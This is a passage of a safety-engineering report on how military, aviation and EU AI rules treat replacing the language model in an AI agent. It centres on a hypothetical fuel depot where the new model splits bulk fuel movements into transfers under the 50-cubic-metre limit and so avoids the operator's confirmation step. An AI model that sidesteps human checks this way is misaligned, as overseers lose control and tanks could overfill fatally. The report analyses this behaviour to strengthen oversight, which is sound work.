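| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing the program must do. If the program leaves that work unspecified or incomplete, it must record the risk given in Table VI.

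| Index | Level of rigor | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

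A category with more control doesn't always require more work. For a catastrophic hazard, moving from category 3 to category 2 changes the index from 2 to 1 and adds code analysis, but moving on to category 1 adds nothing. For a negligible hazard, the index is 4 in categories 1 through 4.

None of these steps uses the likelihood of a mishap, as stated in an appendix to the standard, so good behaviour alone isn't enough to put a model in a more lenient category. The depot's new model starts far fewer hazardous transfers than the old one, but its category depends on what could stop the ones it does start.

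A low index means that the program has to collect more evidence, even for a model that causes fewer accidents. It doesn't mean that the design is unacceptable. The results go into the ordinary risk assessment, where good behaviour does count. Without that evidence, the program would have little basis for believing that the accident rate is lower.

### Two readings of the definitions

On an architectural reading, the category follows from how engineers have connected the software to hardware, people and safeguards. A model swap leaves those connections in place, so the category stays the same. On a relational reading, the category describes what the safeguards can do against this particular software, so a faster or more capable model can change the category even if the connections stay the same.

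Some of the text supports the architectural reading. Category 1 applies to software that acts "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention", and whether intervention is possible seems to depend on the design. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide also tells engineers to map each safety-significant function onto the software's architecture, partly because they may need the map to choose a category.

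The guide's advice on fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that can lead to a hazard, supports the same conclusion. For a quantitative tree, the guide recommends setting the probability of software failure to one, which shows how much safety depends on everything else. Under that assumption, the quality of the software doesn't affect the result.

The definition of category 2 supports the relational reading more strongly, because it requires the software to act while "allowing time for predetermined safe detection and intervention". That time depends on how fast the software acts. In the earlier example, where an operator checks a screen every ten minutes, the faster model usually left the operator too little time to step in, although the screen, the operator and the valve were the same. The notes to category 3 are likewise based on the assumption that safeguards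 can respond within any time-critical period.

The standard also defines a control category as a grade for a software function "in context with its system behavior". The Joint Services guide tells engineers to analyse both what the documents describe and "what you think the system can do functionally", which is close to the distinction between designed and effective authority. The guide also warns that commercial components are especially likely to contain hidden or undocumented functions, and a general-purpose language model is a commercial component with many undocumented abilities.

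The two readings conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who applied the architectural reading strictly would assume that the software might do anything its connections allow, which is also the assumption behind an arrangement-only bound. On this view, the agent belonged in category 2 from the start, so the original grade was wrong and the swap did not change the correct category.

The readings give different answers only if the original engineers relied on something the old model couldn't do. The depot's engineers relied on such a limit when they graded the old model, so they can't consistently ignore its absence when they grade the new one. The loss of that limit is reason enough to reopen the category, whichever reading a program prefers.

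### When unchanged software gains control

Paragraph 4.4.1a is the only part of the standard's rules on software assessment that mentions re-evaluating a category. It applies when legacy software functions become part of a system of systems, meaning a set of connected systems that together provide some capability. All the control categories "should" then be re-evaluated, and engineers should examine how the old functions could contribute to mishaps in the larger system. ("Should" is weaker than the "shall" that the standard uses for its firm requirements.)

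The paragraph would apply directly if the depot connected its agent to a pipeline company's scheduling system. It applies to a model swap only by analogy, because a swap changes the software but not its surroundings. It still shows that the same code can need a new control category in a new setting, so the category depends on more than the code.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows how serious such a change can be. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of which came from the older machines.

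The Therac-20 also had one of the software errors behind the overdoses. There it was mainly a nuisance, because the protective circuits stopped the beam and the machine blew fuses. On the Therac-25, the same kind of error could expose a patient to the full beam. In the standard's terms, removing the safeguards had moved the software towards category 1.

The error appeared when an operator corrected a prescription within about eight seconds, so practised typists were more likely to trigger it than beginners. The manufacturer's safety analysis had assigned tiny probabilities to computer errors, including 10⁻¹¹ for selecting the wrong energy, without justifying them. Setting the software's failure probability to one, as the Joint Services guide recommends, would have drawn attention to the missing interlocks.

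The Therac-25 case doesn't show which reading is right, because removing interlocks changes the architecture. At the depot, nobody removed the operator's confirmation step, but it is less necessary with the new model.

### Grading the fuel depot

The grades for moving fuel in bulk would look like this on the relational reading:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic, because a fire could kill | Catastrophic |
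| Safeguards against an overfill | Operator and high-level switch | High-level switch |
| Control category | 3 | 2 |
| Software criticality index | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis required | No | Yes |
| Risk recorded if the work is incomplete | Serious | High |

The old model fits category 3 because an operator had to complete its command. That grade is slightly lenient, since category 3 also assumes redundant safeguards that work, and the poorly maintained switch catches only half of the overfills that reach it. Under the new model, the operator no longer completes most commands, but the switch can still stop the pump. This fits category 2, which allows for safeguards that only partially mitigate a hazard. If the switch had failed completely, as at Buncefield, the agent would be in category 1, but the index would still be 1.

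The reviewers should grade the function "move fuel in bulk", however many commands it takes, because the hazard comes from the total amount of fuel that reaches a tank. A contractor could object that transfers above 50 cubic metres still need confirmation and therefore still belong in category 3. That is true of the function "start a transfer above 50 cubic metres", but the new model rarely starts transfers that large. Much of the dispute over the category is likely to be about which of these two functions to grade.

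The Joint Services guide helps only a little here. It lists four ways a function can go wrong: it may be unavailable, malfunction, run out of sequence or run at the wrong time. None of these obviously covers ten transfers that each work correctly but together overfill a tank, so an analyst who checked each command against the list separately could miss the problem.

An appendix to the standard offers a cross-check, because it grades software defects by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is Medium if two of these safeguards remain, Serious if one remains, and High if none do. If the agent misjudges the free space in a tank, two safeguards remain with the old model and one with the new, so the risk rises from Medium to Serious. The appendix is only guidance, but counting working safeguards fits the relational reading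 well.

The software tables can therefore show a change that the ordinary risk matrix doesn't. The depot's overfill risk stayed Serious under both earlier estimates for the new model, but the control category changes under both because it doesn't depend on how often the agent starts a hazardous transfer.

Software with an inattentive operator is harder to grade. Category 3 requires a control entity to complete the command, and even a careless click completes it. But the notes also assume adequate detection of faults. An operator who refuses only about one dangerous command in seven, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, hardly meets that assumption. A program should therefore measure how well its operators check commands before relying on them for a category 3 grade.

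### What could code analysis mean for a model?

The extra work at index 1 is an analysis of the code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list questions the analysis should answer, including whether the code implements the intended function correctly, whether its timing and sequence are right, and whether it contains unused code or unintended functions. Engineers can answer these questions for the depot's scaffold, which is an ordinary program. They could find the line that compares a requested volume with 50 cubic metres, and might notice that no line adds up the requested volumes.

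They can't do the same for the model. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and no single weight contains an instruction to split a large transfer into small ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that the parameters of machine-learning models generally have no straightforward interpretation, and that large language models may have billions of them. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the program may not have access to the weights.

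Standard measures of test thoroughness don't help much either. A common one, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. The program that runs a language model mostly does the same arithmetic for every input and has few such decisions. Engineers could cover all of them without learning whether the model would avoid the operator's confirmation step.

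Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, which reports research for the US Navy. They think a program probably could not complete the full level of rigor for an AI function that could lead to a catastrophic hazard. They also ask what it would mean to analyse an AI system's architecture or design when even its developer has a limited understanding of the network. The same question applies at index 2, so the depot may also have had incomplete work, and a Serious risk to record, under the old model.

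Under Table VI, the program manager can either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that the appropriate official can accept a High risk. If nobody can perform the analysis, paying won't help, and the depot can only accept the High risk, change the design or get approval for a different set of tasks.

The standard permits tailored tables, but its appendix advises that they meet or exceed the original level of rigor. A program might propose running thousands of simulated transfers instead of analyzing the code. Those would be good evidence about the model, but index 1 already requires in-depth testing as well as code analysis, so the program would have to explain why more testing makes up for the missing analysis.

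These consequences give a program an incentive to leave the agent in category 3. If staff move it to category 2, they may have to report a High risk that they cannot reduce through analysis. They can keep the old grade and paperwork by adopting the architectural reading.

Changing the design is often better. The depot could add a small program, separate from the agent, to enforce the per-shift limit described earlier. The operator would again have to complete every bulk movement, which would support a return to category 3. Engineers would also have to assess the new program, but it would be short enough to analyse line by line. Their analysis would remain valid after the next model swap as long as the agent couldn't alter or bypass the program.

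### What defence guidance on AI adds

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards similarly treat category 3 as the goal for any software, including AI, that controls safety-significant hardware where the hazard is catastrophic. They acknowledge that this is harder for AI, which may be the only part of a system that reviews the data and makes a decision. They advise documenting whether a person or conventional technology can provide checks and, if not, recording the resulting limits on the system's use.

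They found that engineers can determine the severity, category and index as they would for any other function, and that only the work that follows differs. The proposed test for identifying functions that need this different work has two criteria: whether developers built the function from approximated data, and whether they trained it on only a sample of the cases it could encounter. Any language model meets the second criterion, so the test would flag the depot's agent but could not distinguish Model A from Model B.

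A written justification for the agent's autonomy would be more useful after a swap. Nagy (2022) proposes in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* that contracts require developers to explain why an AI function needs its level of autonomy rather than a lower one. If the depot's explanation included the claim that an operator confirms every bulk movement, a reviewer could test that claim against Model B and find it false.

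Many of the other questions in Nagy's proposal are about training data, such as where it came from, whether there is enough of it and whether an outside party will review it. These questions suit a program that trains its own model for one task. A program that rents a general-purpose model usually can't answer them, and would have to ask them again with every new version.

The same line of research produced fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI, which Green says cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The number of tasks a program performs depends on how much confidence it needs in the function. The researchers developed the tasks on a hypothetical program in which two robots deliver packages, so the work provides a structure for analysis but doesn't show that completing the tasks prevents accidents in service.

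The Defense Department's 2025 guidebook doesn't fill the gap. It accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and that rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalise from particular tests. But it leaves generative AI, and a fuller account of how testing supports safety engineering, to later releases.

Army aviation has looked at a method that depends less on understanding the model. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) identifies system-theoretic process analysis as a technique for evaluating AI systems. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and draw the system's control structure. They then identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen.

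At the depot, starting a transfer is unsafe whenever the receiving tank lacks room for the fuel, whichever model gives the command. An analyst who worked out how that could happen would have a good chance of noticing the gap in the confirmation rule. If the depot had done this analysis before Model A entered service, it could have added the limit on the total, and Model B would have had to wait for the operator too.

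## How does aviation handle a changed software component?

If the depot's agent were installed on an airliner, nobody could legally replace Model A with Model B without updating the records. A certified aircraft's approved design includes the exact version of its critical software, and a change to that design needs approval too. Aviation rules are therefore better than MIL-STD-882E at ensuring that somebody learns of a change. But engineers then have to work out what the change affects, and their usual methods involve tracing its effects through code that people wrote.

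### Levels based on severity

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets objectives for developing and verifying it. The 2011 edition is current, according to *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, a page by RTCA, the American body that publishes the standard. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada use it as their primary document for approving software in commercial aircraft. DO-178C isn't a regulation, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular usually known as AC 20-115D, recognises it as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations.

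The standard has five software levels. Engineers choose one by asking how bad the effect would be if the software failed.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

DO-178C has no equivalent of MIL-STD-882E's control categories, which grade how much control the software has. An overfill at the depot could kill people, so the function that moves fuel would be at level A both before and after the model swap. The depot would therefore have had to meet the full set of objectives from the start.

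Control still matters indirectly. A failure is more severe if the software can push the aircraft further than the crew can correct, so changing how far the software can push it can change the severity and therefore the level. ARP4754, the companion standard for whole aircraft systems, also lets engineers give a component a lower level if an independent component would have to fail as well. If the depot had used this rule to assign a lower level, that level would no longer be justified if Model B bypassed the independent check.

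### Identifying a change and tracing its effects

Aviation authorities first want to know exactly which software is on board. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to the agency's own staff numbered 8110.49A, describes an inspection before official ground and flight tests. Its main purposes are to confirm that someone has loaded an approved, controlled version by an approved procedure and that it is the correct version for that system. (The order used to cover many more topics, but the 2018 revision deleted twelve chapters, mostly because newer circulars deal with the same matters.)

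AC 20-115D adds rules for software that staff can load into equipment already installed on an aircraft. Staff must be able to verify the part number of the loaded software, and the equipment must prevent anyone from accidentally starting a load during flight. A model alias would fail the first requirement because it doesn't identify one fixed model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, staff have no loaded copy to inspect.

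The FAA circular calls for a change impact analysis when a company wants to modify approved software. Engineers determine the extent of the modifications, what they affect and what verification the modified software needs. They then do that verification and summarise the results in a document for the authority. Unmodified software can keep its original approval if its level is high enough for the new installation and its service history is acceptable.

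The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what such an analysis should address. It offers this list as good practice, with less weight than formal guidance. Applied to the depot, it would look like this:

| Item in the FAA's list | After the swap at the depot |
|---|---|
| Software level | Same |
| Development environment, processes and tools | Probably different, but only the model's developer knows how |
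| Processor and other hardware | Same at the depot, unknown at the provider |
| Configuration data, especially if it activates functions | A new model name, if the depot pins its version |
| Interfaces, inputs and outputs | Same |
| Requirements, design, architecture and code | Same scaffold, different model |

For the last item, engineers should consider the parts that a change affects as well as the parts that someone modified. Nobody at the depot modified the statement that an operator confirms every bulk movement, but the new model made it false. A reviewer who followed this advice would have to check that statement, which a comparison of the old and new documents would miss.

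With ordinary software, engineers can trace data and control flow from the changed lines to everything that depends on them, which often lets them limit new tests to a small part of the program. They can't do this by comparing two sets of model weights. A cautious analysis would therefore treat every function that relies on the model's outputs as affected and call for verifying all of them again.

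### Could model weights count as parameter data?

DO-178C's provision for parameter data items might seem to offer a shortcut. A parameter data item is a set of data that influences how software behaves without modifying its executable code, and engineers manage it as a separate configuration item. For example, an engine controller might use such data to correct the readings from its pressure sensor. Model weights fit this definition well, since they can change while the program that runs the neural network stays the same.

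*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that the guidance is meant for cases where someone changes the data without verifying the code again. Section 6.6 of the standard allows this under four conditions. The table applies them to a small network with one narrow task and to a large language model.

| Condition | Small network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| The code correctly handles every data file with the required structure and attributes | Engineers can show this for the arithmetic | Possible only if the new model has the old one's architecture |
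| The code copes with files whose structure or attributes are wrong | Range checks and checksums can achieve this | The same checks would work |
| Engineers can verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce | Arguably, with statistical tests over a defined range of inputs | No |
| The records allow engineers to manage the file separately | Yes | Yes for a local copy, no for a hosted model |

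A language model fails the third condition. Its weights determine almost everything the agent does, and engineers can test only a tiny sample of the unlimited variety of texts and situations it could face.

Storing trained weights as parameter data may be workable for a small network. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, since helicopters have no sensor for it. The network takes 14 flight parameters at 25 successive moments and outputs one number. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, stored the trained weights as parameter data so that they could retrain the network without reopening the records for the code.

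They had to make the code safe for any weights it might receive. They replaced some of the network's usual mathematical functions with ones that cut off values outside a fixed range. They also required the total size of the weights in each layer to stay below what it was before training, and used a formal method to show that no intermediate result would exceed its allowed range.

These limits prevent numerical errors but don't ensure accurate estimates. A network with every connection weight set to zero would meet the size limit, but it would report the same aircraft weight for every flight. The accuracy tests would catch this. On 2,110 test samples, the actual network's average error was 1.9 percent of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3 percent. Valot and colleagues calculated that about 1,800 samples were enough to be 99 percent confident that the true average error lay within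 5 percent of the measured one. A retrained network would have to pass the accuracy tests again.

This kind of evidence is possible because the inputs have known limits and one number measures success, but neither is true for the depot's agent. An average over ordinary orders would also reveal little about the rare sequence that overfills a tank.

DO-178C also has requirements for the data file itself, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group for aviation software standards, quotes. Engineers should show that each element has "the correct value" and is consistent with the others, and at levels A to C their verification has to cover every element. A technician can measure the correct value of a sensor correction, but a single weight in a language model has no such value, because many different sets of weights would produce equally good answers.

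The coverage requirement, by contrast, is too easy for a neural network to meet. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that existing processes such as DO-178 cannot be applied to neural networks. They consider the trained parameters at least as important as the code that processes them.

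Even if an authority accepted weights as parameter data, new weights would still need a review. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) distinguishes files that engineers fill in before certification from files that a factory or airline fills in later. Changing a file of the first kind requires a change impact analysis, new verification and a new certification. Files of the second kind, such as sensor corrections for each engine, can vary without a new certification, but only because the authority has reviewed the process for producing and checking them. To treat weights as the second kind, the depot would need approved tests that could determine whether any future model was safe, and nobody has such tests for a general-purpose agent.

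### Major and minor changes

In Europe, the next step is to classify the change. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* opens the rules on changes to type certificates, which are approvals of aircraft designs. It defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on structural strength, reliability, operation or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The company proposing the change normally classifies it, and approved design organisations can approve minor changes themselves, so how closely EASA examines a change depends on its classification.

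For software whose failure would have major or worse effects, EASA's guidance calls the change major in any of three situations:

- Someone changes executable code at level A or B, unless the change only varies a parameter "within a range already verified".
- The software moves up or down from level A, B or C.
- Someone changes level C code deeply, for example by re-engineering it for a new processor.

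The exception in the first rule suits an adjustment to a single setting, where tests at both ends of the range and in between give good evidence of how the system behaves at other values. A developer might try to use it for new weights because, for instance, all the weights of both models lie between −10 and 10. Engineers would then have to have verified how the system behaves throughout that range, which contains every model of that architecture, good or bad.

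Other parts of the guidance would also make a swap in a critical function a major change. A change is major if it affects functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, or if the company wants to show compliance using methods that EASA has not previously accepted for that kind of change.

The answer is less clear at level C, the highest level that aviation's new guidance on machine learning covers so far. Valot and colleagues, for example, assume level C for their weight estimator. Retraining it would leave the code unchanged, so it is hard to call the code deeply changed. The first such update would probably still be major because the method of showing compliance is new. Once EASA had accepted the method, a company could argue that later updates were minor and approve them itself. That seems reasonable for a network that estimates one number and must pass fixed accuracy tests,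 but it would be risky for a component that chooses its own actions.

### Guidance for machine-learned components

Aviation bodies have spent several years on guidance for machine learning. Nearly all of it concerns small models that a developer trains for one task and then freezes.

EUROCAE (RTCA's European counterpart) and the engineering society SAE International are writing what will be the main industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation, reports that the first issue covers only models that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use this issue for anything above level C. A later issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

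The committee had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to work through and was aiming for publication in June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among standards under development, and the working group's page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

According to the presentation, a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified", with or without known open problems, or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, a retrained model is new software that someone has to qualify before it flies, and the old model's record doesn't carry over automatically. MIL-STD-882E contains nothing this strict about swapping a model.

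EASA takes a similar approach in its concept papers, which set out what it expects until formal standards exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a developer must do an impact analysis after any change to the development environment or to the hardware and software that run the model. The developer should be able to trace each model version back through its training runs to the original data. EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and it will not accept any machine learning at levels A or B. In November 2025 it began turning this approach into formal rules with a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07.

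The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. The first approvals will go only to learned AI. In an early case, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for a small level D neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision.

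Under the FAA's distinction, a language model with fixed weights counts as learned AI. But if the depot refers to the model by an alias and the provider replaces the model behind it every few months, the agent's behaviour still changes in service, in large steps that neither the depot nor a regulator has controlled. The distinction protects against this only if the approval names one fixed model.

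For US defence programs, the closest document is the U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), airworthiness advisory AA-22-02. It warns that the usual testing and analysis may not be enough to verify such functions, which typically don't meet all the Air Force's software criteria. Programs may need a special architecture and tailored criteria, so the advisory recommends consulting the service's airworthiness experts early in development.

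| Guidance | After retraining or replacement | Would it cover the depot's language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ED-324 / ARP6983 | Someone must qualify the new model before use | No, because of its training method and the severity of the hazard |
| EASA's concept papers | Impact analysis if the platform or development environment changes; traceable records for each version | No, for the same reasons |
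| FAA roadmap | The FAA and the applicant agree on terms for each project | The roadmap doesn't rule it out, but the FAA is starting with small, low-risk functions |
| AA-22-02 | No specific rule | Yes, on a plain reading |

The training method matters because developers train language models partly with reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 leaves out. The earlier stage, in which a model predicts the next word of a text, is arguably supervised learning, but the limit of level C would still exclude a function that can cause a fatal fire.

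AA-22-02 is the only one of these documents whose wording readily includes a language model, since it covers neural networks, machine learning, AI and "similar non-deterministic algorithms". It is also the least demanding. A program could consult the experts about Model A, agree on criteria with them and later install Model B without violating anything specific in the advisory. Replacement would be covered only if the program wrote a rule about it into its own tailored criteria.

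### How MCAS gained authority

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of aviation software gaining more control over an aircraft than its safety documents described. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

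Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when sensors indicated both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force. In March 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. It no longer needed the g-force reading, so a false signal from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it.

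The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation separately. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back and the false signal continued, MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty angle-of-attack reading repeatedly activated MCAS. The Lion Air pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

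Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as major in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Aviation rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so a higher rating could have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. In a 2012 simulator test described in the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

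The safety assessment Boeing gave the FAA still listed the 0.6-degree limit after the redesign. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training said they did not. An international review in 2019 found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other.

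The FAA said in 2019 that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it didn't affect the phase of flight the agency considered most critical, at higher cruising speeds. So even a reviewer who knew about the new limit could have concluded that the old assessment was still good enough.

Pilots knew even less. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the system. A jury later acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud.

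### How far the comparison holds

The most important difference from a model swap is that the MCAS change appeared in the specification. Engineers deliberately raised the written limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and anyone who compared the two versions would have found the change in minutes. The corresponding limit at the depot is 50 cubic metres per unconfirmed transfer. The upgrade doesn't change that limit, so the same comparison would find nothing.

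Boeing's engineers also wanted MCAS to have more authority at low speeds and knew why, whereas nobody at the depot or the model's developer decided to give the agent more control over an overfill. The depot's staff wanted an agent that finished more orders, and the developer of the general-purpose model has probably never heard of the depot.

This makes MCAS weak evidence that upgrades cause silent changes in authority, since the group that changed MCAS knew about the change. It is much better evidence that knowledge of a change can fail to reach the people who need it. Those who knew the new limit didn't get it into the assessment, and the people relying on the assessment were unaware of it. A program that detects every model swap could fail in the same way if only the staff who manage the software are told.

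The repeated activations are closer to the depot's problem than the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees is. Each activation stayed within its limit, just as each of the new model's transfers stayed within 50 cubic metres, and in both cases the harm came from the total. An assessment that used the correct figure of 2.5 degrees would still have understated what MCAS could do over a minute. The assumption about pilots corresponds to the term d, the chance that a safeguard stops a hazardous sequence in time. Boeing's rating depended on pilots responding quickly, which real crews facing several alarms at once did not manage.

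But MCAS was much easier to test than a language model. The same false sensor reading would produce the same commands every time, so a few simulator sessions with a persistent fault could have shown the danger. An agent may split a transfer on one run and ask the operator for confirmation on the next. The depot's engineers would need many runs to estimate how often it avoids asking, and would have to repeat those runs for every new model.

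The depot can perhaps learn more from Boeing's redesign than from the original error. Before the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to activate only once for each high-angle event, and never to move the stabiliser so far that pilots couldn't counter it with the control column. The last two changes limit the total effect, whatever triggers the system. The per-shift limit on unconfirmed fuel would do the same at the depot. It would also give the engineers an explicit number, which a model swap otherwise lacks, and anyone who wanted to raise the limit would have to file a change.

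## Which changes reopen an assessment under AI laws and developers' frameworks?

MIL-STD-882E and the FAA's rules don't apply to a civilian company outside aviation, but laws written for AI may. Most of these laws, and the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves, put the duty to re-assess on the company that trained the model. An operator who swaps one finished model for another usually triggers no re-assessment. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, under which an operator who changes a high-risk system enough takes on its supplier's duties.

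### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements including those on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

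According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current deployer continues to use the system. Under the definition in Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

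A model swap normally doesn't change the system's intended purpose, so whether it reopens an assessment depends on its effect on compliance and on whether the provider planned for the swap.

If the Act applied to the fuel depot, the swap would probably affect compliance with the human oversight requirement, because the operator no longer confirms most bulk movements. But somebody would have to test the new model to discover this, and the Act requires a new assessment only if compliance "is affected". *Recital 128* is broader. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A new model is likely to change an agent's behaviour more than a new operating system would. However, recitals only help to interpret the articles, so a provider could insist on the "is affected" wording.

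The provider has more influence over whether a swap counts as planned. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn in use. An agent whose owner replaces one fixed model with another isn't such a system. The words "foreseen or planned" in the definition have no such limit. A provider could therefore write in its first assessment that it expects to update the model, and the swap would literally be foreseen, even though the provider could not have assessed what Model B would do. A plan that set out the tests every new model must pass would be a much better basis for skipping a new assessment.

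CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's paper with input from member companies including Apple and Microsoft, leaves open whether a vendor's model swap counts as a substantial modification. In its example, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when the paper appeared in June. CERRE wants the guidelines to exclude routine updates, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. It also suggests considering a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. Such a check would be useful for an agent that gets several new models a year.

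One possible guide is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a similar definition. According to CERRE, the main test for a software update in the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether the update brings new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. The depot's total risk fell under the more favourable estimate, so an assessor who looked only at that total might call the upgrade routine. The AI Act separately requires human oversight, which gives an assessor a reason to ask about the operator as well.

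A swap can also affect systems that haven't been changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update that improves the ratings could make the alarms less reliable. Each system, judged by itself, might not have undergone a substantial modification, and the Act doesn't make clear who should assess the combination.

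### When an operator becomes the provider

Under paragraph 1(b) of *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider if the system remains high-risk. An operator who changes the model in a vendor's agent could therefore have to carry out the new conformity assessment. The original provider must then supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, but CERRE finds no direct duty on the operator to tell the original provider about the change.

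An operator that switches to a different finished model doesn't become the provider of that model, because switching uses no training compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the threshold in the Commission's guidelines, under which a company that modifies a general-purpose model may create a new one if it uses about a third as much compute as the original training. Even a company that crosses this threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

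These rules work less well for a general-purpose assistant that nobody has assessed as a high-risk system. Suppose staff in a personnel department use one to summarise applications, and an upgraded version with access to the company's files starts ranking the applicants without being asked. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the company never decided to use the assistant for it, and there is no earlier conformity assessment to compare with. Article 25(1)(c) covers people who change a system's intended purpose. CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's behaviour.

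### Dates and older systems

The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and gas supply. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

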